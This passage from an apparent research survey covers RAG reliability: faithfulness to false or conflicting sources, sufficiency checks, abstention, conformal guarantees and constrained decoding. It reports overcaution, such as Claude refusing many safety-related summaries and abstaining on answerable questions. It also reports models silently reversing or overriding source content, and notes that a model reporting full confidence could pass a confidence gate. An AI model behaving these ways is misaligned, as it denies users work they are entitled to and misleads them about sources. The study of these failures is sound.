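The models followed the false sentence less often if they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time, and 71.7% of the time on the best-known subjects. The instruction in the prompt had a larger effect. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 6 to 12% of the time, and the two open models 51 to 71%. A single line in the prompt can therefore largely determine whether a model answers from the document or from memory, but the models did not always comply, so it is not a structural guarantee.

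The same Claude model often departs from its source on other subjects. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which models would accept in one version and reject in the other. The claims covered subjects including health misinformation, social bias, mathematics and politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized about 99% of the documents it would agree with and 66.7% of the others. Asking it to reason step by step first reduced the second figure to 10.3%, often because the model treated the document as parody or a thought experiment.

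Part of this effect comes from training on human preferences. In the open model Tülu 3 70B, the gap between the two kinds of document was 4.2 percentage points before this training and 31.2 after it. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Claude rarely did this, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of such documents. The study counts refusals as unfaithful, although they don't mislead the reader about the source.

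These results conflict less than they seem to. A false statement about an obscure film may contradict little that a model has learned, while a false medical claim contradicts both its knowledge and its safety training. Models also differ, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in the experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad described earlier. The type of fact matters too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote talk, reports that context was least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem for RAG because developers often add retrieval to keep up with changing facts.

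### The dilemma of a false passage

If a search returns a false passage, a model that is perfectly faithful to its sources will repeat it. A model that can override its sources may give the right answer, but it may also override a correct passage. For example, a model that learned an old statute in training might reject the new one as a mistake. Telling the model to override only false passages doesn't help much, because it would have to identify which ones are false.

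One approach is to rank the sources and use the more reliable one when two conflict. This works best when the ranking comes from outside the model and the field has settled rules. In law, for example, a constitution normally prevails over a statute, and an amendment over the text it replaces. Other fields may have no agreed order, and asking a model to supply one may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, and the score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. Ranking also cannot help if the highest-ranked source is wrong.

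A second reply to the dilemma is that the model can report the conflict, rather than assert the false claim or suppress it. It can attribute the claim to the document and add that other evidence contradicts it. Zahraei and colleagues count such an answer as faithful if the summary is accurate and the disclaimer is clearly separate. Gemma 3 27B responded this way to 24.4% of the safety-related documents.

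Models vary in how well they detect conflicts. Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information or more than one answer. The GPT-4 models did so correctly in 89.35% of cases on average, and the small Phi-3 models in only 5.8%. The instruction also lowered accuracy on contexts with no conflict, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

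When retrieved sources conflict, reporting the disagreement seems the better default, because it keeps the answer traceable and lets the reader judge. Ranking the sources is better where a clear rule determines which one prevails. A lawyer asking about current law, for example, doesn't need a repealed section presented as a rival view. Neither approach protects against a false passage if nothing in the search results or the model's own knowledge contradicts it.

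### Where an invented case can still enter

Consider again the user who wants decisions showing that a pedestrian steals sunlight by blocking it from someone's solar panels. A RAG system searches for passages about theft, sunlight and solar panels, and no real decision supports the rule. An invented one could still enter at several points:

1. **The collection.** A web page may already cite an invented case, perhaps because its author used a chatbot. Even a database of genuine decisions may contain the names of fictional cases, since judges who sanction lawyers for citing them often identify them.
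2. **Splitting.** The program may separate those names from the sentence that explains they are fictional. It may also cut a real passage off from the name of its case, and the model may then supply a name from memory.
3. **The search query.** The user's wording can steer the search towards apparent support. An agent may also invent a case, search for it and treat the nearest real result as confirmation.
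4. **Ranking.** A vector search returns the closest passages even if none is close, unless the designer sets a minimum score. The model may then receive ten passages about stolen electricity and rights to light. These add no invented case themselves, but partly relevant material can make a model less likely to admit that support is missing, as *XL-DocBench* (2026) found with one RAG system.
5. **Generation.** The model may write a citation from its weights, or combine the parties from one passage with the year and court from another.
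6. **Further searches.** If an agent puts an invented case in its notes, the case becomes part of the context for the next step, where the model may treat it as something it found.

Search can greatly reduce fabrication when a model generates an answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked every section the models cited against a database of Thai statutes. Without search, 11.1% of the sections cited by GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a model trained for legal work, did not exist. With search, the rate was at or near zero. Several small models that rarely or never used the search tool still invented around a fifth of their citations.

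The strongest models hardly needed search to avoid inventing sections. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none. Court decisions may be a harder test, because an obscure decision is likely to appear in far fewer training documents than a national statute. Even with search, the commercial models often cited real sections that differed from those the court relied on. A strong model may therefore be more likely to answer the sunlight request with a real decision about some other kind of theft than with an invented one.

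## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to answer

A search can return passages that do not answer the question, so the system has to decide whether to answer, search again or abstain. The simplest design leaves this decision to the model, but models often answer even when the passages lack the necessary information. A developer can instead check the evidence separately and withhold answers that are likely to be wrong.

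### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. Suppose a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Miranda v. Arizona*, and the search returns a passage that explains the ruling on police questioning but gives no date. A relevance ranking would put the passage near the top because it is about the right case, but it is insufficient. A passage that gives the date as 13 June 1966 is sufficient.

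A passage that misprints the year as 1967 is also sufficient, because the definition requires the answer to be plausible, not true. Checking for sufficiency therefore cannot protect against false sources. However, a system can use this definition on live questions, because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The definition allows the reader to combine up to four facts, but not to assume a link that the context leaves out. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Inconclusive or contradictory context counts as insufficient.

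Labeling evidence only as sufficient or insufficient hides some useful differences. *CLADE* (2026) points out that a passage can narrow down an answer without settling it. For example, a passage dating *Miranda* to the 1960s narrows down the year but doesn't give it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions with several parts, where the system should answer some parts and abstain on others.

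### Rating the context automatically

Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply the definition. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any about arithmetic or the question's hidden assumptions. The model then answered these, wrote an explanation and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without the example. FLAMe, a model built for rating text that is cheaper to run, reached 88%. It reads long contexts in chunks and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is, so it may miss an answer that depends on facts from two chunks.

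Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) used a different test in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, comparing sufficient and insufficient cases that were otherwise closely matched. For example, if the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, one set of passages names the director and gives his birth year, while the other replaces the birth year with a passage about an award. A rater gets one point for ranking the sufficient case higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing scores 50%.

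With the prompt from Joren and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% on average across six datasets. Part of the shortfall comes from the yes-or-no label, which produced ties on 26 to 57% of pairs. RINSE, a small program that gives a graded score, reached 83.7% and typically took 36.5 milliseconds per question. The score depends on how much of the question the passages cover, on whether at least one of them contains a possible answer, and on a small language model's judgment of the whole set. But on one dataset, in which people had written unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones, RINSE scored only 68.4%, while GPT-6 Luna scored 79.9%.

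### What models do when the evidence falls short

Joren and colleagues also gave the 115 cases to five models and sorted the responses by whether people had labeled the context sufficient (63 cases) or insufficient (52).

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
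| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Even the best model gave some wrong answers with sufficient context, so better retrieval would not have removed every error. On larger benchmarks, the leading models still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the automatic rater judged the context insufficient. Some of these answers relied on facts learned in training, and others were correct guesses between two options.

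Adding context also made some models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures cover all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable, so a fall in abstention could be an improvement. More worryingly, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), an account by two of the researchers, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context, though the second group of questions may have been harder.

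Newer models have superseded all of these, and a more recent study found more mixed results. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The researchers gave the models an old copy of the game's wiki and asked 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later. Models correctly abstained 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time after one search. Retrieval therefore made models more likely to abstain when they should, which the totals from Joren and colleagues could not show.

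But further searching undid some of the gain. When models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-5 mini's rate of correct abstention was 43.0% without retrieval, 70.3% after one search and 52.7% with further rounds. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered average correct abstention among the 11 models tested both ways. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining, though the study did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

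Some models denied that the new features existed. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item, so the armour would give none. The correct answer was four points. Thakur and colleagues do not count such denials as abstentions, because a feature's absence from an old wiki does not show that it is absent from the game. Similarly, if a search for the requested cases about stolen sunlight fails, a model can safely say that it found no supporting decision, but it needs evidence about the law of theft to say that no such rule exists.

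Telling a model to abstain has limited benefit. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 small open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40 to 99% of questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of those with sufficient evidence. Larger models can be overcautious too. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions in the main test despite having enough information, while GPT-5 did so on 6.5%.

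An altered passage is harder to handle than a missing one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and counted only abstention as correct. As the title indicates, instructions to abstain failed on these passages. A sufficiency check would probably fail too, because the altered passage still supports a plausible answer.

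### Selective generation

The obvious safeguard is to block every answer whose context is insufficient, but this would also discard the answers that models get right anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, in a method they call selective generation:

1. **Rate the context.** FLAMe labels the retrieved passages sufficient or insufficient without seeing the correct answer.
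2. **Measure confidence.** The answering model gives its two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, the researchers instead sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct.
3. **Combine the signals.** A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to questions with known answers, estimates the chance that the answer is wrong.
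4. **Apply a threshold.** The system releases the answer if the estimated risk is low enough and otherwise abstains.

The combined score can be written as an estimated probability of being right:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs* + *cp*))

Here *s* is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient, *p* is the model's confidence, and the regression sets *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose these are −2, 1 and 3. An answer with 80% confidence then scores 0.80 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it is not. With a threshold of 0.7, the system releases that answer only if the context is sufficient. An answer with 99% confidence scores 0.73 even with insufficient context, so the system releases it.

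The gate is only partly structural. The model cannot release an answer that scores below the threshold, but it supplies one of the two numbers used to calculate the score. With these invented weights, a model that always reported complete confidence would get every answer through. A designer who wants a stronger safeguard could require sufficient context however confident the model is, but the system would then refuse to answer more often.

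The combined score raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with confidence alone. With a strict threshold, the gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. On MuSiQue, where questions require several linked facts, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight for Gemma, and there was no gain. Gemma got so few of these questions right that its confidence alone predicted most of the errors.

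### Accuracy and coverage

Besides coverage, the share of questions a system answers, developers can measure selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Consider an invented system that receives 100 questions, to which a developer adds a gate that stops 20 wrong answers and 10 correct ones:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 |
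| Declined | 10 | 40 |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy among answers | 67% | 83% |

Accuracy rises, but users receive ten fewer correct answers. The gate does better than chance, since stopping 30 answers at random would remove about 20 correct and 10 wrong ones and leave accuracy at 67%. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *w* points, the system scores 60 − 30*w* without the gate and 50 − 10*w* with it, so the gate is better when *w* is greater than 0.5. A lawyer who might file a wrong answer in court would probably want the gate, while someone brainstorming might not.

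An accuracy figure therefore means little without the coverage at which the developer measured it. *SURE-RAG* (2026), a later system that also checks sufficiency, had an error rate of 16.4% when it answered the safest 30% of questions, 36.0% when it answered half and 54.6% when it answered 70%. Thresholds strict enough to guarantee a low error rate left too few answers to be useful.

In the tests by Chen, Hua and Xiao, putting RINSE in front of the 12 small models reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. Training a model to abstain has a similar trade-off. One such model in the *Minecraft* study abstained correctly 89.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

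### What a statistical guarantee adds

A threshold that worked on past questions may have done so partly by luck. Conformal methods correct for this by using a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers that the developer keeps aside for choosing the threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score each answer by how many of the model's other attempts agree with it. They then choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

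(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of calibration questions, *k* is the number of wrong answers that the threshold lets through, and α is the permitted error rate. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next question as though the system will get it wrong. With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers.

The correction matters most when calibration data are scarce. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) used a related method that aimed to catch 90% of unsupported citations. With 25 calibration cases, an uncorrected threshold caught 85% and the conformal threshold caught 92%. With about 200 cases, the difference disappeared.

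The rule from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers users receive. In the invented example, the gated system answers 10% of the 100 questions wrongly, but 17% of the answers it gives are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the error rate among answers given is more useful, because users can already see whether the system has answered.

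Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit that second rate directly. For each possible threshold, they calculate a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among the answers it would release. They pick the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping this estimate within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit can't be met.

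Such a guarantee can require a lot of data. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance releases 60 calibration answers, of which 10 are wrong. The simpler of their two formulas then shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 32%. With 6,000 answers and the same proportion wrong, the bound falls to about 18%.

All these guarantees assume that calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same pool. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a test that deliberately broke this assumption. The researchers calibrated a check for errors in mathematical reasoning on arithmetic problems, then used it on school word problems. The error rate was 14.8%, against a target of 5%. According to the paper, changing the model or prompt can also make recalibration necessary.

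Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes of its own method. A legal tool could meet a 5% error limit overall while giving wrong answers to 32% of immigration questions, if those made up a tenth of the total and the error rate on the rest was 2%.

A guarantee of accuracy does not ensure a useful answer either. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that delete individual claims with low scores. At strict settings, the filters often left answers empty or uninformative, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. The guarantee also failed when the researchers changed the kind of question or added distracting material.

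For a legal research tool, the calibration set would therefore have to include requests like the one about stolen sunlight, in roughly the proportion that users send them. Joren and colleagues left out false-premise questions when they drew on FreshQA, one of their main benchmarks, so we can learn little about such requests from their FreshQA results. A developer can recalibrate on questions from real users, but someone must first establish the right answers. In the citation study, recalibrating on realistic cases restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more of the citations.

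## Restricting the words a model may produce, and the effect on reasoning

Unlike a confidence gate, which acts on a finished answer, constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. At each step, the system blocks every token that a rule doesn't permit. The rule might require a case name from a fixed list, or output in JSON, a format that puts data into named fields so that other programs can read it. Constrained decoding is a structural safeguard, but since 2024 researchers have argued about whether it makes models reason worse.

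### From a rule to a mask

*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes the method behind Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding. The developer writes the rule as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. A program compiles it into a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states and the moves between them. The machine for a four-digit year has five states, one for each number of digits written so far, from zero to four. Each digit moves the machine to the next state, and the text may end only in the last one.

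A token can contain several characters, so the program has to test every token from every state. For instance, the token "19" fits after two digits but not after three. As *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) explains, the program tests these combinations in advance. For each state, it stores a list of the tokens that leave some way to finish the text correctly, so the system only has to look up the right list during generation.

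A finite-state machine cannot track brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it has a fixed number of states. For nested formats such as program code, the developer instead writes a grammar, a set of rules that can refer to one another and to themselves. A parser, the program that applies the grammar, reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives an early account of this design. It also notes that the system needs access to the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not offer at the time. Major providers have since built constrained decoding into their own services.

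At each step, the system sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which researchers call masking. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

*q*(*t* | *h*) = *p*(*t* | *h*) / α(*h*) if the rule permits token *t*, and 0 otherwise

Here *h* is all the text so far, *p* is the model's own probability and *q* is the probability after masking. The divisor α(*h*) is the sum of the model's probabilities for the permitted tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum the feasible mass. In the earlier Bank of Canada example, the model gave "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. A rule that permits only "cut" and "hold" leaves a feasible mass of 0.4, and rescaling raises "cut" to 0.75 and "hold" to 0.25.

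The lower the feasible mass, α, the more the mask changes what the model writes. At 0.99 the mask changes almost nothing, while at 0.01 the model would nearly always have written something else. Reddy and colleagues measure the change at each step as log(1/α) and call the expected total over all steps the "projection tax". A high tax does not by itself mean a worse answer. If a model would normally start with "The answer is" but the required format starts with an opening brace, the feasible mass at that step is close to zero, yet the model may still write the right answer.

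### Constraints on format, content and reasoning

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the shape of the output, such as a JSON object with a field named "answer", but allows any text inside the field. A validity constraint also limits the content. In a mathematics competition whose answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, it can block any other answer. A reasoning constraint controls how the model works, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

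Validity constraints gave the most reliable gains in the experiments. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B got 53.6% right with a format constraint, and 71.0% when the rule also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". The stricter rule made it supply the missing letter. This works because the question determines the answer's length, so the developer can put part of the solution into the rule. Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. The "step by step" opening usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6%.

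A validity constraint, which limits the model to permitted values, can prevent fabrication if someone can list those values. Constraining only the format does not prevent it, because an invented case fits into a text field as easily as a real one.

### Closed lists and knowledge graphs

A program can limit citations to real decisions by arranging the decisions' names in a trie, a tree in which each branch spells out one name token by token. Names with the same beginning share the first part of the branch. Suppose a search returns three decisions, with names invented for this example: *People v. Adams*, *People v. Young* and *Reed v. Lane*. The model can write only these three names, so it must start with "People" or "Reed", and after "People v." it must write "Adams" or "Young".

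The mask applies regardless of what the model was about to write. If the model had begun to cite an invented case, *People v. Solaris*, to support the claim about stolen sunlight, the mask would turn it into *People v. Adams* or *People v. Young*. The allowed continuations might have had a tiny total probability before rescaling, and their rescaled probabilities might reflect little more than which surname looks more like "Solaris". The output would then cite a real decision that does not support the claim. Unless the list includes an entry for "no supporting decision found", the model has to name a decision.

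Nguyen and colleagues also found, in a small experiment, that a closed list does little to help a model choose the right answer. They asked four models whether film reviews were positive or negative and used a mask to permit only those two words. Qwen3-1.7B was right 81.6% of the time with or without the mask. The other three models did better, but the mask raised the accuracy of only one of them, by 0.2 percentage points. They then blocked the two labels and permitted only substitutes such as "favorable" and "disappointing", without changing the prompt. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points compared with no mask, so a list can also cause errors if it leaves out the words the model would naturally use.

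A knowledge graph can supply a richer set of permitted outputs than a list of names. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) builds a trie from the paths through a graph, so that the model can write only chains of facts that the graph contains. One link in such a chain might be "*Miranda v. Arizona*, decided by, US Supreme Court". *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies the mask only while the model is writing a fact, and lifts it between facts so that the model can reason in ordinary prose. Both designs prevent the model from writing an unlisted fact, whereas the Licensing Oracle described earlier checks claims against a graph after the model has written them.

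The model can still follow a path that exists in the graph but does not answer the question. If a user asks who wrote the *Miranda* opinion, for example, the model could respond that the Supreme Court decided the case. The constraint also does not catch errors in the graph, and in *Decoding on Graphs* it does not cover the prose between the facts.

### How masking distorts the model's odds

Masking can also change which valid output the model is most likely to produce. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with token A or token B. After A, the rule permits only x, which the model would write with a probability of 0.1, and after B it permits only y, which the model would write with a probability of 0.9.

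| Output | Probability without a mask | Share of valid outputs | Probability with a mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ax | 0.05 | 10% | 0.50 |
| By | 0.45 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | – | 0 |

The rule permits both A and B, so the mask changes nothing at the first step and the model picks each half the time. At the second step only one token is allowed, so its probability becomes 1. Masking therefore produces Ax and By equally often, although 10% of the unmasked model's valid outputs are Ax and 90% are By. The mask tests only whether the text so far is valid and does not account for how likely the model is to complete it validly.

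*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this distortion, which can be larger than in the example above. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that permits only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. A model that assigns every string the same probability should produce 00000 once in 17 valid outputs, but with masking it does so half the time.

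The distortion matters for lists of cases. A model may assign a high probability to "People v." mainly because it would go on to invent a decision with that opening. The mask does not penalise this at the first token, so it can favour real cases whose names begin like the invented ones.

The simplest way to preserve the relative probabilities a model gives to valid outputs is rejection sampling, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes as drawing outputs repeatedly and discarding the invalid ones. In the A and B example, this takes two attempts on average and yields By 90% of the time. If only one output in a million is valid, it takes a million attempts on average, which is impractical.

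A decoder can instead correct the probabilities at each step. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, define a token's future validity as the probability that the unconstrained model would complete the output validly after that token. Multiplying each permitted token's probability by its future validity before rescaling removes the distortion. In the example, A gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which rescale to the correct 10% and 90%. Nie and colleagues prove that ordinary masking gives the correct probabilities at a step only if all the permitted tokens have the same future validity.

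They also measured the distortion for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, using the model Qwen3-8B. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two methods give to any set of outputs. The distance is 0.4 in the A and B example and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for the JSON formats. Exact correction removed the distortion, but it requires computing future validity exactly, which is impractical for most grammars.

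Özgü and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that an output will be valid. They generate 1,000 outputs without a mask, record which ones are valid, and train a small program to predict validity from the state of the parser. On average, the estimate left a gap a quarter to a fifth as large as masking did, by a different measure, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. An earlier method that corrects the probabilities by repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as masking. All these methods restore the model's own probabilities, so they improve accuracy only if the model tends to give right answers a higher probability.

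### The dispute over lost reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and reported that models reasoned significantly worse in those formats. Stricter formats tended to do more harm. On classification tasks, however, a strict format could help. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a medical diagnosis from a list. Most models performed almost as well as with free-form answers if they answered freely first and a second step converted the answer to the required format.

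*Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply on behalf of .txt, the company that develops Outlines, disputed these results. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, summarises the reply as showing that the losses for one model, Llama 3 8B, came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a second model to extract the answers. The company had an interest in the outcome, but Castillo found the rebuttal very compelling, though he still maintained that structured output can hurt performance.

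The exchange did not separate two possible causes. A prompt that asks for JSON may change how a model works through a problem, even if nothing enforces the request. The mask may then impair its reasoning further. Researchers can distinguish the two effects by running the same prompt with and without a mask.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Masking lowered it by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, but raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%. This suggests that most of the loss comes from asking for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another analysis that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

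Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked them to use a format. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with JSON, perhaps because the model's training for structured output had concentrated on that format.

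Reddy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested six older open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that Lee and colleagues also used. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. The largest model's score fell from 76.0% to 70.8% with the description, and to 47.6% when the mask was added.

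The conflict is smaller than it appears from the averages. The closest match in the study by Lee and colleagues uses the same problems in JSON. There, masking lowered the scores of four of the six models by a further 3.5 to 10.9 points and did not lower the other two. Much of the difference remains unexplained and may come from the models, the exact formats or the decoding software.

Restricting output seems to harm small models the most. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on simple problems with known answers. A mask that allowed only the answer raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs with the correct format but a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. However, SmolLM2 became more accurate with the mask because it had done so poorly without it.

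Ray also had one of these models turn requests into calendar entries. All its outputs passed the format check with and without the mask, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. In one, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and the model scheduled 180 minutes, which any calendar program would have accepted.

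This result is puzzling, because a mask that removes only invalid tokens should hardly affect a model whose outputs are already valid. The decoder may have enforced stricter rules than the format check, such as a fixed field order or fixed spacing. Ray found that SmolLM2's results on the other problems changed with the decoding software, which also suggests that some losses come from the implementation and not from masking in general.

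Nguyen and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a mask, keeping the prompt and required format the same. In the cleanest test, nine models solved GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in ordinary prose, and another model then extracted each answer from the finished reasoning. Masking the extraction step raised accuracy for all nine, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The researchers attribute the losses in earlier work mostly to differences in prompts and formats.

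Some of the larger reported gains from masking depend on strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K in JSON without a mask to restrict its output, and 86.7% with one. The unmasked score was so low because only 0.2% of the outputs passed the format check, which rejects even correct JSON if the model wraps it in code-block markers. A program that stripped those markers might have recovered many of the answers.

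The evidence supports Nguyen and colleagues on the narrow point that masking a final answer rarely hurts. It does not show that masking is harmless when it also covers the reasoning, as in the tests by Reddy and colleagues. None of these studies included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, whose performance may drop less.

### The October 2026 proof and its premises

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, masking cannot lower the expected accuracy. The model must have finished its reasoning before the mask applies, and the prompt and reasoning must be the same with and without the mask, so that the mask affects only the final answer. The rule must permit the correct answer. At each step, at least one permitted token must have a probability above zero, or the model could not continue.

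The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of these by the feasible mass at that step:

*P*(correct, with mask) = *P*(correct, without mask) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α*ₙ*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the correct answer. Each feasible mass is at most 1, so dividing the answer's probability by these masses cannot lower it. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and the feasible mass is 0.8 at one step and 1 at all the others, masking raises the probability to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

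The proof and the distortion result are consistent because they compare masking with different alternatives. In the A and B example, suppose By is correct. The model produces it 45% of the time without a mask and 50% with one, so accuracy rises, as the proof requires. With rejection sampling, it would produce By 90% of the time. Masking is therefore better than accepting whatever the model writes and counting invalid outputs as wrong, but in this case it is worse than retrying until an output is valid.

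The proof also concerns only the probability of a correct answer, but a system designed to limit fabrication has to consider wrong answers separately. Without a mask, the model in the example produces By 45% of the time and Ax 5% of the time. The other 50% of its outputs are invalid, so a program can detect them and abstain. With a mask, the model produces the wrong answer, Ax, 50% of the time, and a format check can't detect the error. Coverage rises from 50% to 100%, but accuracy among the answers given falls from 90% to 50%. Ray's main experiment shows a similar shift from visible failures to wrong answers in the correct format.

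Each of the proof's main premises can fail in practice. The prompts differ when a developer compares a request for JSON with a request for an ordinary answer, so the proof does not rule out losses like those Lee and colleagues found.

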